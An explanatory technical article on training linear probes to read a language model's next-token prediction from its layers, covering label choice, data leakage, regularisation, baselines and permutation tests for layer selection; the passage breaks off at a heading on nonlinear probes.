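# Linear probes for next-token predictions in language models, and the baselines they must beat

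## What a next-token probe measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers while the model stays frozen. They can train one probe per layer to predict the token the model is about to output. The probes' scores then show at what depth a linear map can recover that token.

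A next-token probe measures something fairly narrow. A high score at some layer is consistent with several explanations of what the model is doing there, and some high scores can be achieved without the model at all.

### From text to a next token

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to study grammatical agreement. For simplicity, we treat each of its five words as one token. The verb that follows should be "are" because the subject is "keys", but the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular, which makes "is" an easy mistake.

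A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. It starts as the vector that the model looks up for the token there. Every layer adds an update to it, which comes from attention and a small feed-forward network. In these models, attention copies in information only from the current and earlier positions, and the feed-forward network then works on each position separately. The activation at a given layer and position is the value of the residual stream there.

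At the fifth position, the stream begins as little more than a code for "cabinet". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in general, the first layer's vector encodes hardly anything beyond the current token. So for the model to output "are", attention must at some layer carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet". The last position matters most because the model computes its prediction from that position's final activation alone, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains. Next-token probes normally read the same position at an earlier layer.

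After the last layer the model applies a final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The product of a token's row with the normalised activation is that token's logit, its score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of v = exp(logit of v) / sum of exp(logit of u) over all tokens u

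If the logit of "are" is two units higher than that of "is", "are" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. "The model's choice" means the token with the highest logit, which the model outputs under greedy decoding. Chat systems often sample from the probabilities instead. The model's choice may differ from the text's next token, the one the human author wrote, which after this prompt might have been "were" or "door".

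### The probe and where it came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear probe its name and its usual form. At layer k, with activation h, the probe computes

softmax(W h + b)

where W holds one row of weights per class and b one constant per class. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the model alone. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system, which take readings without altering what they measure. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The idea had close relatives. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general framework to work from 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

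Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, the probe's validation error was 99% on the raw input, 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the last, with an almost unbroken fall in between. They found this regularity surprising because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

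A probe's accuracy can rise with depth even though processing cannot add information about the input. Alain and Bengio explained that a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use a representation, not how much information it holds. The same applies to language models. A prompt fully determines the model's prediction, so in that sense the information is present before the first layer. But a next-token probe reads a single position, and attention brings information into that position from others. Rising accuracy with depth can therefore mean that information has arrived or that information already present has become easier to read, and the probe's score does not distinguish the two.

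### Why the last layer is a special case

We know before training that a linear probe can recover the model's choice of next token at the last layer. The logits are by construction a linear function of the normalised activation, so a probe that reads that activation can use the unembedding matrix as its weights.

A probe on the raw activation, before normalisation, needs one more step. Many recent models use root mean square normalisation (RMSNorm), for which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, give the formula: divide each coordinate of h by RMS(h), the square root of the mean of the squared coordinates, and multiply it by a fixed gain g learned in training. Write w for a token's row in the unembedding matrix. Then

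logit of v = (1 / RMS(h)) × sum over i of (w_i × g_i × h_i)

RMS(h) is positive and the same for every token in the vocabulary, so dividing all the scores by it doesn't change which is largest. A linear probe with weights w_i × g_i and no constants therefore picks the model's highest-scoring token on every prompt, though its probabilities will generally differ from the model's.

For example, let h = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0.5), with rows (1, 2) for "are" and (2, −1) for "is". Then RMS(h) is about 3.54, and the logits are about 1.98 for "are" and 1.13 for "is". The probe that skips the division by RMS(h) gives 7 and 4, so it also ranks "are" first.

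Older models often use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and usually adds a learned bias vector at the end. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that RMSNorm does neither. The probe's weights can absorb the mean subtraction because it is linear. The bias, however, adds a fixed amount to each token's logit after the division, so the equivalent amount before the division depends on the activation's size. If a bias in the toy case adds 1 to the logit of "is", that token now wins by 2.13 to 1.98. To match this, a probe that skips the division must add a constant above 3 to the score for "is". If the activation doubles to (6, 8), the model's logits don't change, but the probe's raw scores become 14 and 8, and the constant has to exceed 6. In general, there may be no fixed set of weights and constants that reproduces the model's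 choice exactly from the raw activation. The approximation should be good if final activations vary little in size, and a probe on the normalised activation remains exact.

A linear probe is therefore expected to succeed at the last layer. If a trained probe scores below 100% there, the shortfall reflects the fitting or a normalisation bias, not what the model knows. Success is more informative at earlier layers, where the model's construction doesn't guarantee it.

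Theorists have asked how much linearity next-token training guarantees. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that any feature the model reads out through a linear map must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. The theorem depends heavily on its definitions, since it counts something as a feature only if a linear map can already recover it. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. That network reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some training runs, the model still learned a circular arrangement of the numbers, and the linear probe succeeded too. Evidently, a model with a nonlinear output layer can learn representations that a linear probe can read,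 but it does not have to.

Two other results concern the vector that enters the output layer and give no guarantees for probes on intermediate layers. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in every model with a given next-token distribution or in none of them. One of these properties is a version of linear probing. Wang (2026) points out in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that training does not distinguish a representation from an invertible linear transformation of it, provided the token vectors change to match. In principle, this ambiguity does not hurt a linear probe, because the probe's weights can undo the transformation. Wang also splits a probe's excess error into a part inherited from pre-training and a part due to the limited number of labelled examples.

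### Decodable, settled, used

Write-ups of probing results often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

- A token is *decodable* at a layer if a linear probe trained on that layer's activations predicts it, on prompts held out from training, better than a predictor that never sees the activations.
- The model has *settled* on a token at a layer if its own output step, applied to the activation there, already ranks that token first and continues to do so at every later layer. (The logit lens is the standard tool for this.)
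- The model *uses* the information if changing it inside the activation changes the output.

A probe can decode the next token before the model has settled on it. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a probe at a middle layer may detect that the subject is plural. If it learned in training that plural subjects go with "are", it will correctly predict "are". The probe's weights supply the step from "plural" to "are", which the model itself may not take until several layers later. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes recover the identity of the current token with high accuracy in the earliest layers. A probe on those layers can therefore make cruder predictions by learning which tokens tend to follow the current one.

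He and colleagues measured a gap of this kind across training time instead of depth. They call information *available* once a linear probe can decode it from the final hidden state, and *natively expressed* once the model's own unembedding matrix scores the right answer above the wrong one. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher score than "are" on the cabinet prompt. When they applied the unembedding matrix from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher. In both Pythia-1B and the larger Pythia-6.9B, subject number was available before it was natively expressed. The argument about the last layer still holds, because it concerns a probe for the model's choice, which at step 1,000 would correctly return "is". The probes in the agreement experiment were trained to predict the correct label.

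The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses is wider, and Belinkov treats it as a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe after the model, on a separate objective, so its success establishes a correlation between activations and labels but not that the model's computation depends on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately decode the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but those vectors had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the vectors at those positions did influence the answer, though probes could decode the count only weakly. These networks gather their answer at a separate summary token, so information still at an object's position in the final layer may not reach the answer. The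 last position of a text prompt feeds the output directly, so the mismatch there could well be smaller.

A probe's accuracy can also fail to show where to intervene in models that handle language. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a classification probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. The probe used all 4,096 coordinates at the last input token and scored 1.000 at all 32 layers, although interventions had their largest single-layer effect at layer 5. A weaker probe, restricted to a single direction, was informative over roughly the first half of the network but did not single out layer 5.

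### Why accuracy needs something to beat

The definition of "decodable" above includes a comparison, without which the word means very little. Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that returns a score of 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?", which we can't answer from the score alone.

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 1,000 prompts, and the model predicts "are" on 900 of them. A classifier that always guesses "are" scores 90%. A linear probe can do the same without using the activation, if its weights are zero and "are" has the largest constant term. A score of 90% on these prompts is therefore no better than constant guessing, and a score of 92% is better by only 20 prompts. If the most common token accounted for only 5% of the prompts, 90% would be a striking result. The accuracy of always guessing the most common class is called the majority baseline. A probe's margin is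 its score minus the score of a named baseline on the same held-out items.

Even a large margin over the majority baseline can mislead. Alain and Bengio ran probes on a small, untrained network for classifying handwritten digits. The ten digits were about equally common, so always guessing the same digit would be right about 10% of the time. On the network's random features, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2%. The 98% accuracy reflected the digits and the probe's own training, since the network had learned nothing.

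He and colleagues designed their comparisons with such cases in mind. They balanced the labels in their two-way tasks, so chance accuracy is 50%. They also compared each probe with one trained on the model's activations at step 0, one given only the prompt's tokens, and one given random numbers instead of activations.

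## Choosing what to predict and collecting the data

Every training example for a next-token probe pairs an activation with a label. Researchers can label the same activation in different ways, and their choice determines what the probe's score measures. Suppose a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and assigns "is" a probability of 0.5, "are" 0.3 and "were" 0.1, while the text continues with "are".

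| Target | Label for this prompt | What a probe that beats its baselines shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | "is" | A linear map can recover the token the model is about to output |
| Text's next token | "are" | The activation helps to predict the text, whether or not the model makes the same prediction |
| Full output distribution | 0.5 for "is", 0.3 for "are", 0.1 for "were", 0.1 spread over the rest | A linear map can recover how the model divides probability among the candidates |
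| Choice within a small set, here "is" or "are" | "is" | A linear map can recover which of the two the model favours |
| Part of speech of the model's choice | verb | A linear map can recover the kind of word to come, though perhaps not the word |

A probe over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of compute to train because it has one row of weights per token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes linear probes that predict neighbouring tokens of the text, including the next one, from activations in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which have vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each probe took six to eight hours to train on a workstation GPU. Probes for a digit, for yes or no, or for the letters A to D need only a handful of rows.

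When the set of possible answers is small, as in a multiple-choice question, the letter the model outputs and the answer that letter stands for are separate targets, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats them that way. If "yes" is always option A, a probe can't distinguish the two. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids this by shuffling which letter goes with which answer and labelling each example with the answer. A next-token probe would use the letter as its label instead, because that is the token the model outputs.

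The probe's position also matters because, when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the next token is usually part of the reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before the model mentions an option may detect that upcoming mention rather than the final answer. It proposes fitting a probe for the next mention at the same position and checking that the final-answer result still holds when the two are compared.

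For the full distribution, the label is a list of probabilities. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and q(v) the probe's, training minimises

− sum of p(v) × log q(v) over all tokens v

which is smallest when the two distributions are equal. This target preserves near-ties that the model's choice throws away. *Future Lens* (2023) compares two linear versions of a related idea for tokens further ahead. One predicts a distribution over the vocabulary directly, and the other predicts a later hidden state.

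### When the model is wrong

A probe trained on the text's tokens can use any pattern in the activations that helps predict the text. In the cabinet example, a probe that detects the plural subject can answer "are" and be marked correct even though the model predicts "is", while a probe that tracked the model perfectly would be marked wrong. The model's choice is therefore the right label for studying what the model will output and how early that output can be predicted.

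The two labels can often differ. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary next-token prediction and tested it on LAMBADA, a set of short stories whose last word depends on context from before the final sentence. The model predicted the last word correctly 43.6% of the time. LAMBADA is hard by design, so the labels probably agree more often on ordinary text. The researchers used the text's tokens as labels in their own probes, which suited their question of how much information about upcoming text different training methods leave in the final layer.

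In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes for both kinds of label on the same activations. They gave Gemma 2 2B IT three-digit additions such as "327+471" and recorded the activation at the equals sign. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the next token is the hundreds digit of the answer. If the model outputs 8 for this sum, the label is 8 for the model's choice and 7 for a text with the correct answer. They balanced the 800 sums so that the model got half of them wrong.

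Multi-class logistic regression, which this report calls a linear probe, recovered the model's digit with about 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers. When trained on the correct digit instead, it also passed 90%. The two results can't come from the same signal, because the model's digit was correct only half the time. The form of the label also mattered, since a linear regression that treated the digit as a quantity and rounded its output did badly at every layer.

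Sun and colleagues found that small nonlinear probes could read the digits of both operands at layer 5, with accuracies between 88% and 100%, but that probes could recover the correct sum well only in deeper layers. This counts against the idea that the probes did all the arithmetic. The researchers think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model's output step fails to decode fully than that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

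The same thing can happen at the last layer, where a probe can by construction find the model's choice. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials a model got wrong, a linear probe on the final-layer activations found the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The model had chosen a different answer on all of these trials, so it would be wrong to call the correct answer "the model's prediction".

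### Which token, and how strongly

The model's choice of token doesn't show how close the alternatives were. In the cabinet example, the logit of "is" exceeds that of "are" by log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51. A probe can learn to predict this difference by regression without being able to identify either token. A probe that correctly predicts "is" may still be unable to distinguish a small difference from a large one.

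A short forum post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, describes a regression of this type on Llama-3.2-1B. The experiment uses least squares to fit a linear map from a layer's activation at position t to the logit that the model assigned, at position t−1, to the token that actually appeared at position t. R², the share of the variation in the label that the fit accounts for, was above 0.6 in the second half of the layers, except the last. Always guessing the average label would give an R² of zero.

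The label is a logit from position t−1, and by position t the model has already read the token that logit was for. The result therefore concerns how well the previous prediction turned out, and gives little information about the strength of the prediction the model is about to make. Measuring that strength would require a label from position t, such as the logit of the model's top token there.

Some of the R² may also reflect which token is at position t, if the model tends to give common tokens higher logits. A regression on that token's identity alone would show how much. A raw logit is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such a shift doesn't affect the log-probability.

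### Collecting the data

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, sampled 1,200 token sequences from The Pile, a large public text collection, and set aside 200 for validation. They had each model continue the sequences by greedy decoding and stored its activations. For each layer, they trained probes to predict the generated tokens, both the next one and those several steps ahead. Greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable token, so the next token in the text is also the model's top choice, and the two labels are the same. They could differ if the model sampled its continuations randomly.

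Researchers who want to study human-written text can run it through the frozen model once to get the model's predicted next token at every position. It's easy to store the text's actual next token at the same time, along with the current token and identifiers for the document and prompt template. Without those identifiers, it's hard to split the data properly later.

The model predicts the token at position t+1 from position t, so the activation must also come from position t. An off-by-one error pairs each activation with the token the model has just read. Linear probes recover that token easily in early layers, so very high accuracy there is a reason to check the indices.

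Software conventions cause other errors. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) found that the library it used for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct numbers the embedding as layer 0 and applies the final normalisation to only the last hidden state it returns. This normalisation reduced the average length of the activation vectors from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28. Yen also warns that a duplicated beginning-of-text marker can change a probe's results. This can happen when a chat template inserts the marker and the tokenizer then adds another.

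Before training, the researcher should count how often each label occurs in the training and test sets. A few tokens may account for much of the data, which affects how to score the probe. Some test labels may never occur in training, so the probe cannot learn them.

A large number of examples can also make a result look more precise than it is. Ma and Rui computed confidence intervals of roughly half a percentage point either side, using about 21,000 positions from 200 validation sequences. That calculation treats the positions as independent, but positions in one sequence share a topic and much of their context. If each sequence counted as only one independent example, the interval could be as wide as seven points either side. The true uncertainty is probably somewhere in between.

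### Leaks between training and test

If a researcher shuffles all positions and holds out a fifth of them, most test positions have close neighbours in the training set. Adjacent positions share nearly all their context, and an unusual name that recurs in a document can be the right label many times. A probe can then score well by using cues that identify the document. Splitting by document prevents this, provided the researcher first removes duplicate documents. Ma and Rui's split by sequence serves the same purpose.

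When prompts are built from templates, all prompts from one template must also go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, if hundreds of questions differ only in a name or a number, a probe may learn which answer usually goes with which wording. This precaution doesn't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that detect errors in written reasoning. Keeping all variants of a problem together changed their AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by at most 0.003 in any of five models.

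Splitting by document still leaves the same current tokens in both the training and test sets, so a probe can reuse simple patterns it learned in training, such as "the" after "of". Researchers can prevent this by splitting by current token, so that no current token appears in both sets.

Related word forms should also stay on the same side of the split. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) keeps "bodies" and "legs" out of the test set if "body" and "leg" are in the training set. He et al. tested the effect of this grouping with a probe on the vocabulary rows of Pythia-160M. Under an ordinary split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in training. Grouping the variants lowered median balanced accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841, so most of the result remained. The drawback for next-token probes is that very common tokens such as "of" must go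 entirely to one side, so the test set no longer resembles ordinary text.

In carefully balanced data, leakage can lower test accuracy instead of raising it. Suppose a dataset always pairs "The keys to the cabinet" with "The key to the cabinet", which has the label "is". If the singular version is in the training set and the plural version is in the test set, a probe that has memorised "cabinet" will wrongly predict "is" for the plural. Yen saw this effect with pairs of nearly identical examples that had opposite labels. Under a random split, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It rose to 0.56 when he kept both members of each pair on the same side of the split.

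The same mistake can raise a score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version that tested probes on rows derived from their training pairs. After Kirin split the data by pair and made some other corrections, the score of a probe that judged single replies rose from 21.75% to 54.9%, and the score of one that judged the difference between two replies fell from 84.5% to 61.5%.

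Even without matched pairs, holding out one item changes the balance of the rest. If half of 100 examples are labelled "are" and half "is", holding out an "are" leaves 49 "are" labels among the other 99, while holding out an "is" leaves 50. A probe that finds no signal falls back on the training average, so it rates "are" slightly less likely exactly when "are" is correct. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) showed that logistic regression on purely random data gets an average AUROC of 0.23 under leave-one-out cross-validation, when a fair test would give 0.5. The paper's remedy is to drop one random training item with the opposite label each time, which here leaves 49 of each. Larger test folds with exactly the same class proportions also work.

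### Restricting and balancing the labels

A researcher who wants to compare predictions of "is" and "are" can choose and label prompts in two ways. One is to keep every prompt and label it with whichever of the two words has the higher logit, even where the model's top prediction is another word, such as "was". The probe then learns a preference that may never show in the output. The other is to keep only the prompts where the top prediction is "is" or "are". The labels then match the model's actual output, but the result applies only to those contexts.

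If a dataset keeps only the examples a model gets right, the model's answer and the correct answer are always identical, so a probe's success can't show which of the two the probe decodes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) keeps only the runs in which the model's final answer is right, in order to study successful computation. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), which studies the choice between "a" and "an", keeps only cases where the model's top prediction matches the article in the text.

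Discarding examples from the middle of a range makes a task easier. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict whether a model would give a confident answer. They labeled the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity as confident and the quarter with the highest as unconfident. (Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to its own tokens.) They dropped the middle half, so the scores apply only to clear cases.

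Balancing also changes the population of examples. If a model gets 95% of its sums right, a probe that perfectly predicts the model's digit also scores 95% on the correct digit, so the two targets are nearly impossible to separate. Sun and colleagues split their data evenly between right and wrong answers, which lowers that score to 50%. However, their accuracies come from a set with far more errors than such a model would normally make, and a probe trained on balanced labels will tend to predict rare tokens too often on ordinary text.

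## Fitting a probe at every layer

Fitting a next-token probe is ordinary logistic regression with one class for each possible token. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b in softmax(Wh + b) to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over the training examples of

− log(probability the probe gives to the example's label)

An example contributes 0.11 to the loss if the probe gives its label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

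Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each example, it changes token v's row of W by

step size × (y − q) × h

where q is the probe's current probability for v, and y is 1 if v is the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose the only classes are "is" and "are", all weights start at zero, and the activation (3, 4) has the label "are". Both words start with a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the row for "are" becomes (0.15, 0.2) and the row for "is" becomes (−0.15, −0.2), while the two constants move to 0.05 and −0.05. The scores for this activation are now 1.3 and −1.3, which gives "are" a probability of 0.93.

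Because the problem is convex, different optimisers reach the same loss if they run for long enough. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses at most 200 iterations of L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss to choose better steps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, making 1,000 passes over the training set with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent.

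A complete run usually goes like this:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, keeping related prompts together.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the training set, and use those numbers to standardise all three sets.
3. At each layer, fit one probe on the training set for each candidate strength of the penalty on large weights.
4. At each layer, keep the probe that does best on the validation set.
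5. Score that probe once on the test set.

Standardising matters because some coordinates of the residual stream vary far more than others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that two coordinates dominate the variation in Pythia 12B from layer 4 onwards. A coordinate with a small range needs a large weight to have any effect, so without standardisation the penalty would suppress it merely because of its scale. The probe stays linear because its weights can absorb the shift and the rescaling. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses cross-validation, testing on each part of the data (fold) in turn. It recomputes the scaling from the training folds each time, which keeps the test data from influencing the probe's inputs.

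### The size of a full-vocabulary probe

Qwen3-1.7B has activations of width 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so a probe over the whole vocabulary has 2,048 × 152,000, or about 311 million, weights. Kazei records this model's activations at 29 depths, which are the embedding and the output of each of the 28 blocks. Such a probe at every depth would need about 9 billion weights in total, more than five times as many as the model itself.

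Data is a bigger problem than memory. Only examples in which a token is the label can train its row to favour that token. Ma and Rui trained on 1,000 sequences, which contained about 105,000 positions if they were as long as the validation sequences. With that much data and Qwen3's vocabulary, at least 47,000 rows would have no positive examples. The actual number would be much higher, because common tokens take up most of the positions. This reduces accuracy less than the counts suggest, since tokens that are rare in training are rarely the right answer in testing.

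There are several ways to shrink the probe. The table gives the number of weights that training must fit at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B.

| Probe | Trained weights |
|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary, unrestricted W | 311 million |
| Whole vocabulary, activation reduced to 200 dimensions | 30 million |
| Whole vocabulary, W of rank 64 | 9.9 million |
| Square map followed by the model's own unembedding matrix | 4.2 million |
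| Ten digits only | 20,480 |

Using a small label set reduces the work of fitting probes the most. Ashok and May found that about 1,000 examples were enough for high accuracy in most of their tasks, where probes predicted one of a few possible model behaviours rather than a token from a whole vocabulary.

Dimension reduction usually means principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps at most 200 dimensions before training a probe for token identity, and Kazei keeps 16. PCA ignores the labels, so it can discard a direction that varies little but distinguishes them. Still, a probe using just two components of Qwen3's activations distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing the more common class.

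A low-rank W also passes the activation through a narrow bottleneck, but training fits the bottleneck to the labels. W becomes the product of a 152,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 2,048 matrix. The drawback is that the scores of all 152,000 tokens depend on only 64 numbers.

The square map is a learned 2,048 × 2,048 matrix that translates the activation at an early layer into the form that the model's unembedding matrix takes as input. Because the unembedding matrix comes from the model, every token has a usable row, even if it never appears in the probe's training data. Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens this way. They report that training a new unembedding matrix instead takes considerably more steps and larger batches, and often produces worse predictions.

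Regularisation leaves the size of W alone and makes large weights expensive. The most common form, the L2 penalty, adds

λ × (sum of the squared weights)

to the loss. If λ is close to zero, the probe is free to memorise. If λ is very large, the weights shrink towards zero and only the constants are left, so the probe guesses the commonest token every time. A square map can shrink towards the identity matrix instead of zero. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* adds a mild penalty of this kind to its probes for the current token. For a next-token probe that uses the model's output matrix, the identity map would leave the activation as it is, so the penalty would favour the model's own reading over a relearned one.

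### More coordinates than examples

A linear probe can fit any labels if the activation has more coordinates than there are training examples. Each example imposes one equation on the weights, and 100 equations with thousands of unknowns nearly always have an exact solution. Training accuracy is then 100% whether the labels are real or random, so it isn't evidence that the activation encodes the labels.

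Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, faced this problem with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The activations had 8,192 coordinates, but there were only 100 prompts. The model responded to 42 of them with something like a request for clarification and answered the other 58. Jalal-Kamali fitted a probe at every fourth layer to predict which kind of response the model would give, using the activation at the last prompt token.

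The probe was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, scored by five-fold cross-validation. Each fold held 20 prompts with roughly the same mix of labels. A second round of cross-validation within the other 80 prompts set the penalty strength, so the 20 test prompts influenced neither the weights nor the penalty. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50% despite the 42–58 split.

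Jalal-Kamali then shuffled the labels and reran the entire procedure, 200 times per layer. The shuffled scores show how well the same pipeline does when the labels are unrelated to the activations. If k of the 200 shuffles score at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/201, so it can't fall below about 0.005. Each layer is compared with its own shuffled scores, which is right for a layer chosen in advance but doesn't correct for reporting the best of all the layers.

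Refitting a logistic regression hundreds of times at every layer is slow. *Excess Separability* (2026) avoids this by using ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty. Ridge regression's held-out predictions are a fixed matrix times the list of labels, so each new shuffle of the labels requires only one matrix multiplication. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. It does not establish whether ridge and logistic probes rank the layers in the same order.

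### Picking the best layer

Suppose the activations contain no information about a two-way label, and a researcher tests a probe at each of 29 layers on 200 balanced prompts. Each score will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the 29 scores were independent, the best of them would average about 57%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the best score will average less than 57% but still more than 50%.

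Choosing the best layer can raise a probe's score above chance even when the labels are shuffled. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on shuffled labels in four models, using medical questions written in four styles. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, slightly below chance. The best layer for each of the 16 combinations of model and style averaged about 0.56, and the highest reached 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, above all the shuffled scores, but a score of 0.60 with real labels would have been very weak evidence.

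The correction is to include the search in the shuffling:

1. Fit probes at all layers with the real labels and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels once, use that same shuffle at every layer, refit everything and record the best score again.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Compare the real best score with the shuffled best scores.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same idea to similarity scores between models and traces it to Westfall and Young's 1993 "maxT" procedure. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the correlation between neighbouring layers, so the correction is no stricter than necessary. If the data has groups, labels should be shuffled only within them. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), a study of probes on protein models, shuffles labels only within each protein, because moving them between proteins would make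 the shuffled task differ from the real one in other ways. Similarly, for prompts built from templates, labels can be shuffled within each template that has more than one answer.

The corrected threshold can be high when data is scarce. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, trained probes to distinguish 42 famous names from 42 invented ones in four Polish language models. With the best layer selected separately for each shuffle, 5% of the shuffled searches exceeded an AUROC of roughly 0.70 to 0.74. This threshold is high partly because of ordinary sampling error with only 84 names. The real probes scored well above it, at 0.99 to 1.00.

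Results closer to the significance threshold can lose significance after correction for the number of layers tested. Yen tested a probe trained on a different dataset and got an AUROC of 0.665 at layer 28. Compared with random directions in activation space at that layer alone, the p-value was 0.02 or 0.03, depending on how he drew the directions. After a Holm correction for 21 layers, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the smallest p-values were 0.39 and 0.61.

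Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing the layer on separate data. *Character Information in Language Models* divides its data into three folds, picks the layer that does best on two of them and reports that layer's accuracy on the third. Reporting the peak across layers instead would have raised its average scores by 0.001 to 0.019, which is negligible for most purposes. Kazei points out that the bias also affects margins over baselines. Picking the best of 29 probes gives more chances of a high score by luck than picking the best of four baselines, so a margin of a point or two may be due to this alone.

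A permutation test checks only whether chance could explain a probe's score. One of Yen's comparisons separated claims that differed only in the version of the text, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 with the lowest p-value the test allowed. The labels were certainly readable from the activations, but they were already in the prompt.

### Checking the fit at the last layer

Because the unembedding matrix is linear, a well-fitted probe for the model's choice should score close to 100% on the normalised final activation. A researcher can therefore test the fitting procedure by training a probe on that activation, with the same data, penalty and number of steps as at the other layers, and measuring how far its score falls below 100%.

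Training accuracy helps locate the fault. If it is also low, the optimiser stopped too early, the penalty is too strong, or a dimensionality reduction such as PCA has discarded information the probe needs. If training accuracy is near 100% and test accuracy is much lower, the probe needs more data. Given Belrose and colleagues' experience with new unembedding matrices, an unrestricted probe over the whole vocabulary will probably fail the check unless it has a lot of both training time and data.

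When the check fails, the scores at earlier layers are best read as lower bounds on what a linear map could recover. Suppose a probe scores 60% at layer 12 and 80% at the last layer. A better fit would probably score higher at layer 12, but we can't tell how much higher. Correcting the layer 12 score by adding 20 points or dividing by 0.8 would assume that the fitting problem is equally bad at both layers. Even when the check passes, the probes at earlier layers may be poorly fitted, because the classes there may lie closer together and need more examples to separate.

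The check applies to published results too. Sun and colleagues' probe for Gemma's digit reached only about 92% accuracy in the last layers. Gemma uses RMSNorm, so a normalisation bias can't explain the shortfall. The most likely reason is a shortage of data, since they used only 800 sums, fewer than the number of coordinates in one activation. Their curve may therefore understate how early the digit becomes readable.

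### Linear and nonlinear probes

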